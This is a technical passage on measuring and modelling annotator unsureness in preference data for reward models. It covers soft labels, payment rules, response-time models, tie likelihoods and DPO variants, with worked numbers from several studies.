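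Probabilities also take time to collect. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), 248 people labelled small, blurry photographs. They gave the most likely category, an optional second category, the probability of each, and any categories they could rule out. The researchers turned these answers into soft labels. Models trained on soft labels from about six annotators per image performed about as well as models trained on single clicks from about 51. But a full answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a click, so six full answers took about 192 seconds per image and 51 clicks took about 92.

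Much of the benefit may not have come from the probabilities. When the researchers kept only each person's top two categories and gave them equal weight, the test loss was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full answers. The margins of error were about 0.06. On a second set of test labels, the gap was larger (2.45 compared with 2.36) but also within the margins of error.

Soft labels had the greatest advantage over clicks when each image had only one or two annotators. This is encouraging for preference learning, where comparisons often have only one label. The extra time should also matter less. A comparison has two options, so the annotator needs to enter only one probability, and Collins and colleagues estimate that each entry on their form takes about 6.4 seconds. If an annotator spends two minutes reading two long answers, that adds only about 5%.

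The calibration results are harder to apply to preferences, because a bird has a species but no such fact settles which goldfish poem is better. Being right could mean agreeing with an expert or with most other annotators, or making the same choice next week. Someone might be well calibrated about one of these and overconfident about another. In the photograph study, participants were told to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might answer. If annotators followed that instruction with the poems, they would predict which one is more popular, and their confidence in that prediction could differ from their confidence in their own preference.

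Stiennon and colleagues counted an annotator's choice as correct if it matched the researchers' choice. For each annotator, they found the point on the nine-point scale above which the annotator's choices should agree with the researchers' 80% of the time on average. This method doesn't assume that a score of seven means the same thing to everyone, but it needs many questions answered by both the annotator and the researchers. With 25 answers from one annotator, an agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

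### Paying for honest answers

Payment affects whether annotators admit they are unsure. Suppose a question with a known answer pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and s for "unsure". An annotator with probability p of being right expects to earn p by answering, so "unsure" pays better whenever p is below s. If s is 0.75, someone who is 60% sure expects to earn more by pressing "unsure", while someone who is 90% sure expects to earn more by answering. With two options, a blind guess is right half the time, so s has to be above 0.5 for anyone to gain from pressing "unsure". If an accuracy bonus pays nothing for "unsure", annotators always expect to earn more by guessing.

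The same payment also rewards people who don't read. Suppose half the comparisons are clear and half are near-ties, and a careful reader gets 95% of the clear ones and 55% of the near-ties right. With s at 0.75, the careful reader answers the clear ones, presses "unsure" for the rest and earns an average of 0.85 per question. Someone who presses "unsure" every time earns 0.75 without reading anything. Lowering s to 0.6 increases the extra pay for careful reading from 0.10 to 0.175 per question, but then people who are 70% sure will answer instead of admitting doubt.

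Shah and Zhou's *Double or Nothing* (2014) proposes a payment rule for getting workers to skip questions when their confidence is below a threshold T. The employer mixes in check questions with known answers and scores each one 1/T if the worker gets it right, 1 if the worker skips it and 0 if the worker gets it wrong. The bonus is proportional to the product of these scores rather than their sum. If a worker believes an answer has probability p of being right, giving it multiplies the expected bonus by p/T. Skipping leaves the expected bonus unchanged, so answering pays better exactly when p is above T.

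With T at 0.5, each right answer doubles the bonus, hence the name. Preference comparisons need a higher T, again because a blind guess is right half the time. If T is 0.75 and there are three checks, three right answers multiply the bonus by 2.37, two right answers and a skip multiply it by 1.78, and three skips leave it unchanged. Any wrong answer reduces it to zero.

Shah and Zhou prove that the multiplicative payment is the only one that both makes honest skipping the best policy and gives no bonus to workers who get every check they attempt wrong. The additive payment fails the second condition, because one wrong answer and two skips would still earn 2s. But the multiplicative payment is harsh. Even an annotator who is right 95% of the time has a 14% chance of making a mistake in three checks and losing the whole bonus.

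A bigger difficulty for preference learning is that there is often no answer key. Researchers could write one, but Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of a set of summary comparisons. If T were 0.75, a researcher paid according to a colleague's key should therefore skip a typical comparison. A majority vote could serve as the key, but then annotators would be paid for matching the popular answer, and someone with firm but unusual tastes would do best to claim to be unsure. The key could instead cover only obvious pairs, whose answers are undisputed, but annotators can recognise these pairs as checks, and those who do have no financial reason to be honest about near-ties.

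Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring reliability by consistency instead, such as whether an annotator gives the same answer later, with different wording, and with the outputs in the opposite order. The overall score could be a weighted average of these measures, or the lowest one, so that a single failure would be disqualifying. This needs no answer key, but basing pay on it would be risky, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, while one who honestly wavers over near-ties would lose money.

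A simpler option is to pay annotators by the hour, as the summarisation project did, regardless of how many comparisons they complete. Hourly pay doesn't reward honesty about being unsure, but it removes the incentive to press whichever button is quickest.

### Signs of misuse

Some annotators will press "unsure" to save effort. The clearest sign is that they also press it on easy pairs, such as a good poem and a page of gibberish. Christiano and colleagues told contractors who judged Atari clips to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused, and to play the game for five minutes before starting, which would have cleared up some of the genuine confusion. But annotators who are discouraged from pressing "unsure" may guess instead, and their guesses enter the dataset as preferences.

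Removing the button may have the same effect. In the HelpSteer2 preference data, annotators favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. "Slightly better" ratings account for 3.7 points of that 5.1-point gap. This would happen if hesitant annotators chose the response they had read last, although Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

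People tend to give high ratings on confidence scales. Most ratings in the music study were fairly high, and many answers in the bird study were 100. High ratings may be justified if the pairs were easy. A better test is whether the ratings predict anything. If an annotator's "much better" choices match other people's no more often than their "slightly better" choices do, the grades contain no useful information.

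Different groups of annotators can use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3, annotators from the labelling company Scale AI graded the general, science and coding pairs, and their average grades cluster around "better" for one answer or the other. Annotators from another company, Translated, graded the multilingual pairs, and their averages cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar answers.

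Neither the company nor the source of the prompts explains the pattern alone. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for the HelpSteer2 preferences, which cluster around zero. The coding prompts came from the same collection of user conversations as the multilingual ones, yet the coding grades are strong. Both groups would need to judge some of the same pairs to separate these explanations.

Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool, which makes it possible to compare annotators with one another. They also included the same type of comparison task in most batches to check whether annotators' standards were changing over time. Without a fixed reference like this, a rising rate of unsure answers could mean either that annotators are getting careless or, as in Meta's data, that the outputs are getting better.

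## Inferring unsureness from response times, repeated questions and disagreement

Annotators can also show that they are unsure without reporting it. They may take longer to answer, answer differently when asked the same question again, or disagree with another annotator. Some of these signs are easy to collect, since labelling software can time every click, but all of them can also have other causes.

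### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model from psychology explains why close choices tend to take longer. In this model, someone comparing outputs A and B keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts up if the person values A more and down if they value B more, and a bigger utility gap makes it drift faster. Random noise also pushes the total up and down. The person chooses A if the total reaches an upper boundary, a, and B if it reaches a lower boundary, −a.

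If the drift is v and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = a × tanh(av) / v,

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. When v is zero, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with d = 2av, so the two models make the same predictions about choices, and the drift-diffusion model adds predictions about time. With boundaries at 1 and −1, it predicts:

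| Drift | Utility gap d | Probability of the better output | Mean time | Standard deviation of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Response times still distinguish large gaps between outputs when choices barely do. Doubling the drift from 2 to 4 halves the mean response time but barely changes the choices, because people already pick the better output 98% of the time at a drift of 2. To tell a pair with drift 2 from a pair with drift 4 by two standard errors, a learner would need about 230 choices on each pair, or about 9 response times.

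The advantage is reversed for the near-tie and the clear case (gaps of 0.4 and 2), where a learner would need about 17 choices on each pair, or about 78 response times, to tell them apart. So even if annotators behave exactly as the model assumes, response times are better for separating strong preferences from very strong ones than for finding the pairs that people are unsure about. A single slow answer is weak evidence of a near-tie, because times on the same pair vary by much more than the difference between the two pairs' mean times.

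The model also implies that when one person compares one pair, their choice is independent of how long they take. A slow answer is evidence that the gap is small, but it's no more likely to be wrong than a quick answer by the same person to the same question.

### Learning a reward from choices and times

Suppose the dataset records a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. With boundaries at 1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals the drift. This gives 0.76/0.76, or 1, in the clear case and 0.197/0.987, or 0.2, in the near-tie.

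Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, turn this identity into a training method. The difficulty is that most comparisons get one answer, so nobody knows the average time for a particular pair. A second model has to predict it, and if that prediction is 10% too high, the estimated reward gap comes out 9% too low. Their loss corrects for this:

loss = [Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t]²

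Here Y is the choice, T is the observed time, t is the predicted average time, r₀ is a rough estimate of the drift from choices alone, and r is the estimate that training adjusts. If either t or r₀ is right, the error in the other cancels out. If both are wrong, the remaining error is roughly the product of their errors. In the clear case, with t 10% too high and r₀ 10% too low, r is less than 1% too low.

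Sawarni and colleagues prove that this method has a large advantage when rewards are weighted sums of known features. As the rewards get bigger, the error of a learner that uses only choices grows exponentially, because choices between options with very different rewards carry almost no information. With response times, the error grows only polynomially. The proof assumes that the drift-diffusion model is true and that everyone has the same reward function.

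All of their experiments use simulated choices and response times. In one, a neural network supplied the true rewards for 2,000 comparisons. Adding response times reduced the mean squared error of the learned reward from 13.1 to 9.3 at the lowest boundary they tried, and from 20.2 to 10.1 at the highest. They also measured regret, the reward lost by picking whichever option the learned model scores higher. The gains in regret were smaller (from 0.30 to 0.25, and from 0.38 to 0.31), and a simpler loss without the correction did almost as well.

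Their most realistic experiment used prompts and images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's preferences between AI-generated pictures. A scoring model supplied the rewards, and the drift-diffusion model generated every click and response time. The results are good evidence that the method works if people behave like the drift-diffusion model, but they don't show whether people do.

Some human evidence comes from outside AI. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) studied people who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to 100 of each person's choices and response times, then used it to predict 40 more choices. The model's average error rate was 6%, and it predicted choices more accurately than a model trained on choices alone.

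### When annotators want different things

Response times could also help when annotators have different tastes. For example, three quarters of annotators might mildly prefer A, with a drift of 0.5, while the rest strongly prefer B, with a drift of −2. The average drift is −0.125, so B is worth slightly more to the group. But A gets 55% of the votes, so a Bradley–Terry model would score A higher. Response times provide the missing information about the strength of these preferences, because the people who prefer B take 0.48 units of time on average and the people who prefer A take 0.92.

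*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate the average drift. Each choice counts as +1 or −1, multiplied by a weight that depends only on how long it took. With boundaries at 1 and −1, the weight is 3 for a choice made at time 0.25, 1 at time 0.5, 0.16 at time 1, and almost zero at time 2. The paper proves that the weighted choices average out to the true mean drift, whatever the mix of tastes. If the boundary is unknown, it is estimated mainly from the fastest answers, and the paper proves that the drift estimate still converges to the true value as data accumulates. The method works even if everyone is anonymous and answers only once.

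The proof relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same boundary. The boundary represents caution, so a naturally hasty annotator would be treated as having stronger preferences than a careful one. The weights also grow without limit as response times approach zero, so an annotator who clicks without reading could have more influence than anyone else.

In simulations with a shared boundary, the error of the Bradley–Terry estimate stopped falling after a certain amount of data, while the error of the new estimate kept falling. Echenique and colleagues also tested the new estimate on people, returning to the choices between money now and money later and using 13,793 choices by 98 people. They tried to recover the average person's relative weights on amount and delay from a sample of anonymous answers. With 5,000 answers, the cosine similarity to the target was about 0.998 for their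 estimate and 0.993 to 0.994 for the Bradley–Terry estimate. Both were close, with angles of about 4 and 6.5 degrees from the target. Since nobody knows the true weights, the target itself came from Bradley–Terry models fitted to each person separately.

### Ranking comparisons by speed

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the much weaker assumption that an annotator's faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences than their slower ones. The method uses only the order of the response times.

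It groups comparisons by annotator and ranks each group, or a small part of it, from the fastest answer to the slowest. A comparison's score is the reward model's current predicted reward for the output the annotator chose minus its predicted reward for the other output. An extra entry, called the anchor, has a fixed score of zero and always comes last. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the observed ranking under the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of rankings. In this model, the probability that an entry comes next is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the remaining entries.

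Suppose an annotator chose A over B in 20 seconds and C over D in 60 seconds, and the reward model predicts gaps of 2 and 0.4. The probability of the ranking is

[e^2 / (e^2 + e^0.4 + 1)] × [e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + 1)] = 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45.

If the reward model predicted a gap of 0.4 for the fast comparison and 2 for the slow one, the probability would be only 0.13. A Bradley–Terry model would give the two clicks a joint probability of 0.53 either way, so fitting it to them would not favor one set of gaps over the other.

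The anchor keeps the direction of each preference in the training signal. Without it, the reward model could satisfy the ranking with gaps of −1 and −3, favouring the rejected output in both comparisons. If a group contains only one comparison, the probability that it beats the anchor is e^gap / (e^gap + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Each comparison with no recorded time can therefore form its own group and train the model in the usual way.

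Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices and response times, with five groups of answers representing annotators who work at different speeds. The method matched the accuracy of a Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% of the data, and it also learned the relative sizes of the gaps better, by a metric they designed for this purpose. However, the full training sets had only 50 comparisons. When the drift-diffusion model generated the times, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.7%, the smallest gain of the three settings. Ranking all the answers together instead of within groups reduced it to 69.9%, so the method depends on the grouping.

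They also tried the method with the real annotation times in MultiPref, but it failed. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, it scored 47.2%. Ranking the comparisons at random scored 47.7%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that ignored time scored 52.6%.

The same method scored 55.6% when it ranked comparisons by how strongly each pair's four annotators agreed instead of by response time. It matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But it needed four labels per pair to measure agreement, while the Bradley–Terry model used one, so it used 2.8 times as many labels in total. The ranking method seems to work when its signal is good, and the response times in MultiPref were a bad signal.

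### What else makes an annotator slow

Annotators spend much of their time reading. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 150 seconds to read two 300-word answers and 25 seconds to read two 50-word answers. If deciding takes 5 seconds on an easy pair and 10 on a hard one, text length will account for almost all of the difference in recorded times.

In MultiPref, the typical annotator's response times had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among the four annotators, so people agreed very slightly less on pairs that took longer. When Kaufmann and colleagues compared only texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05, because part of it had come from people agreeing a little less about longer texts.

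The MultiPref times also include time spent on other parts of the form, such as rating each answer's truthfulness and writing a justification. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times might be more useful in a simpler task. A dataset builder could also start the clock only after the annotator has finished reading, for example by showing the two buttons when they reach the end of the second answer, though this would miss any deciding they do while reading.

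Sawarni and colleagues subtract an estimate of reading time from the response time, and they prove that small errors in the estimate have very little effect on the reward. But with long texts, the errors may not be small. If someone skims one answer and reads the next one twice, the estimate could be off by more than the whole decision time.

Caution can also be mistaken for unsureness. An annotator with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1 picks the better output 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Another, with a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 2, picks the better output just as often but takes 3.05 units. Comparing each annotator only with themselves solves this problem if their caution is constant, but the same person may be careful in the morning and hasty by the end of a shift.

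Distractions lengthen response times, so a phone call during an easy comparison makes it look like the hardest of the day. Ranking comparisons by response time, rather than using the times themselves, limits the damage, because a ten-minute delay then has no more effect than one just long enough to put that comparison last. Kaufmann and colleagues also found that rankings of two comparisons were much more robust to bad signals than longer rankings.

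Quick answers are ambiguous too. An annotator who knows nothing about number theory may see at once that they can't judge a proof, so they guess and move on. Because they had to choose, their quick guess looks like a strong preference instead of a lack of knowledge.

### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question, or asking it in different words, tests an annotator's answers more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for existing repeats in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers out of 100. They found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%).

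In 44 of those pairs, the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were exactly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine greeting |
| Constructed preference | A judgement that the person makes up on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model |
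| Measurement artifact | A fault in the task or its execution, such as careless reading | 4 | 47 and 1 for an answer that just repeated the prompt |
| Genuine preference | A real view that may not have settled yet | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

These percentages are shares of the inconsistent answers, so they don't mean that 57% of PRISM scores reflect no preference. The classification also depends partly on how the researchers judged the content. They classed inconsistency as a non-attitude if the exchange gave people no plausible basis for a preference, and as a constructed preference if it raised competing considerations. So their finding that inconsistency over generic content was always a non-attitude follows largely from their definitions.

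Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating, rewording and reordering questions, and asking different questions about the same value. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were out of 100, to test the effect of rewording. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

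In the most extreme case, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference that depends on surface wording. But the request rated 0 mentions maximising power output, and someone who doesn't know how reactors work could mistake it for an ordinary engineering question. In that case, the person would have a stable view about danger but lack the knowledge to recognise the danger in this request.

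The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings are biased towards leniency and don't simply average out.

At least part of this has a more mundane explanation. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 will rarely give the same item two ratings 15 points apart, so they will look consistent and strict whether or not they read the prompts. Removing annotators also shrinks the panel, which flips some close votes by chance. A fair test would compare the 18.6% with the effect of removing the same number of annotators at random. Even if filtering had the larger effect, that wouldn't show which verdicts were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether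 filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Whether inconsistency means there is no preference

Someone with a real but weak preference is almost as inconsistent as someone with none. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who answers the same near-tie twice will contradict themselves 48% of the time, compared with 50% for a pure guesser. Telling the two apart by two standard errors would take about 100 answers to the same question, and nobody will judge the same two poems 100 times. In the clear case, the contradiction rate is 21%, so even a fairly strong preference produces many reversals.

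A changed score can also be a sign of conflicting values. The person who scored the answer about Kanye 87 and then 54 may value both balance and frankness, and may have been thinking about balance the first time and frankness the second. Scores out of 100 are also less stable than comparisons, because people can use the scale differently on different days and still put the answers in the same order.

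Inattention could also explain the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with content and wording. A few careless people therefore can't have caused all of it, but someone who passes an occasional check can still skim a greeting.

They also consider the objection that a better noise model could cover all these cases. They reply that an annotator with no preference and one swayed by wording need different treatment, so adding parameters to a single noise distribution would blur the difference. The two do need different treatment, but a model can include separate components for guessing and for wording effects. The harder problem is that two or three answers per person are too few to tell which component produced them.

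Repeated questions are more useful for estimating how reliable a whole kind of question is. In the small retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 59% of their "slightly better" choices and 74% of their "much better" ones. If every pair in a group had the same gap, these rates would correspond to gaps of about 0.9 and 1.7. The true gaps could be smaller, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

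### When two annotators disagree

Disagreement is the easiest of the three signs to find in existing data and the hardest to interpret. Two people who choose differently between a long answer and a short one may both be certain of their tastes, or they may both have guessed. With boundaries at 1 and −1, the drift-diffusion model predicts:

| | Both certain, with opposite tastes (drifts of 2 and −2) | Both unsure (drifts of 0) |
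|---|---|---|
| Chance that they disagree | 96% | 50% |
| Chance that one of them gives the same answer again | 96% | 50% |
| Mean time | 0.48 | 1.00 |

A large panel would split 50/50 whether its members were all unsure or were certain but evenly divided, and a Bradley–Terry model would learn a gap of zero in both cases. That gap is accurate for the unsure panel but wrong for every member of the divided one, who each have a gap of 4 in one direction or the other. If an AI system picked an answer at random, the unsure users would be no worse off, but half of the certain users would get an answer they clearly disliked. Asking users how much detail they want would help the certain ones and waste the others' time.

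Zhang and colleagues make a strong case that many real disagreements involve differences in taste. Besides length and unclear prompts, they found disagreements over formatting (20% of the MultiPref cases they examined and 32% of the HelpSteer2 ones), the style of creative writing (14% and 22%), and how technical an answer should be (10% in both). In 20% of the MultiPref cases, both answers were refusals and annotators disagreed about how the chatbot should refuse, such as with a flat apology or an explanation of what was wrong with the question. These figures overlap because a disagreement could have several causes.

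Researchers grouped ten causes of disagreement into four classes (unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors) and concluded that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. But they inferred these causes from the text and did not ask the annotators for their reasons. When three of the researchers labelled the same 50 examples from each dataset, their agreement beyond chance was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

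Their definition of a diverging preference also favours this conclusion. They left out pairs on which every annotator recorded a tie or a slight preference, so most pairs where everyone was unsure would have been dropped before the analysis began.

Only some of the remaining pairs show a clash between annotators who were sure of their choices. In MultiPref, annotators firmly preferred opposite answers in only 11% of all pairs, which is under a third of the diverging pairs. In the other diverging pairs, at least one side had only a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, the figure was 15%, or well over half of the diverging pairs, although the researchers inferred preference strength from separate helpfulness scores for each answer.

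Standard reward models treat strong disagreement between annotators much like agreement about which answer is better. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict average helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, on a five-point scale. The model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed which was better, 1.34 points apart when they had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 points apart when they agreed the answers were tied.

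The dataset therefore needs to keep the strength of each annotator's answer as well as the split in votes. A dataset builder who has only one forced choice from each person can show a sample of the split pairs to the same people again, with the two responses in the opposite order. Asking new annotators would only confirm that the vote is close, but if the original annotators mostly stick to their first answers, the split probably reflects stable differences between them.

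## Unsure answers in the reward model's likelihood

The standard training objective can't represent an unsure response, even when a dataset builder has good evidence that it means the outputs are nearly equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B add up to 1, which leaves none for "unsure". Statisticians met this problem long before AI, for example in the wine tastings that Agresti (1992) describes, where tasters compare chardonnays in pairs and may have no preference. They solved it by adding a third probability for that answer. The loss for an answer is still minus the log of the probability that the reward model gave it.

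### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, rests on a threshold of perception. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges can't detect small differences. Suppose an annotator perceives the true gap d plus some random noise. The annotator chooses A if the perceived gap is above a threshold η, chooses B if it is below −η, and is unsure in between. If the noise has the same distribution as in the Bradley–Terry model, and σ(x) is short for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), then

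P(A) = σ(d − η)

P(B) = σ(−d − η)

P(unsure) = 1 − P(A) − P(B).

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from two requirements. Among annotators who make a choice, the odds of A against B should stay at e^d, as they are under Bradley–Terry. The probability of an unsure answer should also be proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities, which is the square root of their product. Giving A a weight of e^(d/2) and B a weight of e^(−d/2) meets the first requirement. The product of those weights is always 1, so the second requirement gives the unsure answer a constant weight, ν. Dividing each weight by the total turns it into a probability:

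P(A) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

P(B) = e^(−d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

P(unsure) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν).

The Min-δ model that McElfresh and colleagues fitted to kidney decisions is the same thing with the gap doubled and ν = e^λ.

With η = 1 and ν = 1, the two models predict:

| | Rao–Kupper, d = 0 | Rao–Kupper, d = 2 | Davidson, d = 0 | Davidson, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
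| Chooses A | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Chooses B | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Unsure | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Odds of A against B | 1 | 15.4 | 1 | 7.4 |

The models differ most in the last row. Under Rao–Kupper, an annotator picks the worse output only if noise pushes the perceived gap below −η, so an unsure button removes a larger share of the mistakes than of the correct choices. At a gap of 2, 94% of the annotators who make a choice pick A, compared with 88% under forced choice. Under Davidson, the button removes the same share of both, so the figure stays at 88%. Dropping the unsure answers would therefore inflate the estimated gap to 2.7 under Rao–Kupper but leave it at 2 under Davidson.

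In the kidney survey, the popular patients received a larger share of the votes when coin-flip answers were dropped than under forced choice. This result could fit either Rao–Kupper or Davidson because the vote totals pool 15 questions. If people used the coin more on close questions, removing those answers would raise the overall share under Davidson too. A better test would give the same pair to many annotators, both with and without the coin option.

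In both models, an unsure answer pulls the estimated gap towards zero, or has no effect on it if it is already zero. The pull is stronger under Rao–Kupper. At an estimated gap of 2, one unsure answer pulls with a strength of 0.68 under Rao–Kupper and 0.29 under Davidson. For comparison, an ordinary click pushes an estimated gap of zero with a strength of 0.5.

Developers can set η or ν in advance or learn it together with the rewards. Chen and colleagues assumed that evenly matched outputs tie half the time, which means an η of 1.1 or a ν of 2. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for AI-generated video, uses an η of 1.6, which implies that evenly matched videos tie two thirds of the time.

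### Training on ties without a reward model

Chen and colleagues built both formulas into direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from clicks without a separate reward model. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts and on translations into English from Chinese and French. No annotator had called any pair in this data a tie. For each sentence to translate, a language model wrote 32 translations and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst became a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores became a tied pair.

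The researchers first treated the tied pairs as ordinary preferences, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner. Adding them to the clear pairs this way made DPO's translations worse. When they used either tie formula instead, the translations were about as good as with DPO on clear pairs alone, and the language model moved less far from its starting point.

The effect on the gaps was larger. On held-out Chinese sentences, with the weakest penalty on drift, DPO trained on clear pairs gave the tied pairs an average gap of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, so most tied pairs had a near-certain predicted winner. Training with the Rao–Kupper formula on both clear and tied pairs brought the average to 0.0 and the standard deviation to 1.3. It also raised the share of tied pairs classified as ties from 33% to 72%, but lowered accuracy on clear pairs from 87% to 75%.

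Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, found too few datasets with ties labeled by humans, so they used language models as annotators. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen2 whether the two answers in each pair of HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, were equally good. Llama 3 labeled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. The researchers then trained DPO and a Rao–Kupper version of it on mixtures with different shares of ties. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and won clearly when every pair was a tie.

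That last result suggests that ordinary DPO made the model worse by training it on the recorded winners of tied pairs. It isn't evidence that the other model learned anything from the ties. DPO starts with every gap at zero, where an unsure answer has no effect, so a model trained only on ties should hardly change.

### Soft labels

A simpler approach keeps the Bradley–Terry model and changes the target. A soft label q replaces the definite winner with a number between 0 and 1, and the loss becomes

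loss = −q × ln σ(d̂) − (1 − q) × ln σ(−d̂).

This pushes the estimated gap d̂ upwards with strength q − σ(d̂), which reaches zero when d̂ = ln(q / (1 − q)). A target of 0.7 therefore pulls the gap towards ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. If the estimate is zero, the label raises it with strength 0.2, and if the estimate is 2, the label lowers it with strength 0.18. An unsure answer becomes a target of 0.5, as in Christiano and colleagues' work. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, similarly counts a tie as both a win and a loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025).

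*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the best argument for soft labels. The loss is linear in the label q, so with enough data only the average label for a pair matters. If that average equals the share of people who would choose A, soft labels lead to the same rewards as binary labels, but with less noise. Suppose 80% of people would choose A. Binary labels then have a variance of 0.16. If annotators instead answer "A" (1) 60% of the time and "same" (0.5) 40% of the time, the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06, so the same precision takes about three eighths as many labels.

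To get annotators to meet this condition, the researchers suggest telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This gives the label a definite value, but it requires annotators to predict other people's answers, as the instruction in the photograph study did.

Without such an instruction, the condition can easily fail. If annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model with η = 1, a gap of 2 gives an average label of 0.73 + 0.22/2, or 0.84, and the estimated gap converges to 1.67. Under Davidson with ν = 1, it converges to 1.31. Liu, Ge and Zhu worked out the Rao–Kupper version of this shrinkage for a different case, in which annotators who see a tie have to choose and pick at random. The average label is the same, so the same formula applies:

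estimated gap = d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))], where θ = e^η.

The shrinkage can never exceed ln[(1 + θ²) / 2θ], which is 0.43 when η = 1.

Liu, Pan and colleagues object that a reward model only has to capture the overall direction of people's preferences, so an extra tie parameter adds complexity for no benefit. The numbers partly support this objection. With η = 1, gaps of 0.4, 2 and 4 shrink to 0.32, 1.67 and 3.58, which is between 79% and 90% of their original size. A developer who tunes the penalty for moving away from the starting model will compensate for most of that. The shrinkage would matter more if annotators were unsure much more often on one topic than on another with the same gaps.

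Liu, Ge and Zhu tried to undo the shrinkage in ordinary forced-choice data by subtracting the bias during DPO training. With a small language model, accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at the best setting, θ = 5. All four accuracies they report are multiples of 1/240, which suggests they tested on only 240 pairs. If so, the gain has a standard error of up to about 4.5 points. With a larger model, the corrected version beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama 3 as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen2.

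The correction also depends on people picking at random when they see a tie. If they instead pick whichever output seems slightly better, then by Rao and Kupper's reasoning P(A) = σ(d), and there is no bias to remove. In the kidney survey, people who would have flipped a coin appear to have picked the popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose.

### How much graded soft labels help

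Liu, Pan and colleagues tested soft labels in a favourable setting. A large reward model supplied the labels, which the researchers generated so that the average was always correct. They trained two small reward models five times each and tested them on the RewardBench benchmark.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks (0 or 1) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, with ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
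| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. But accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset was between 93% and 94% with every kind of label.

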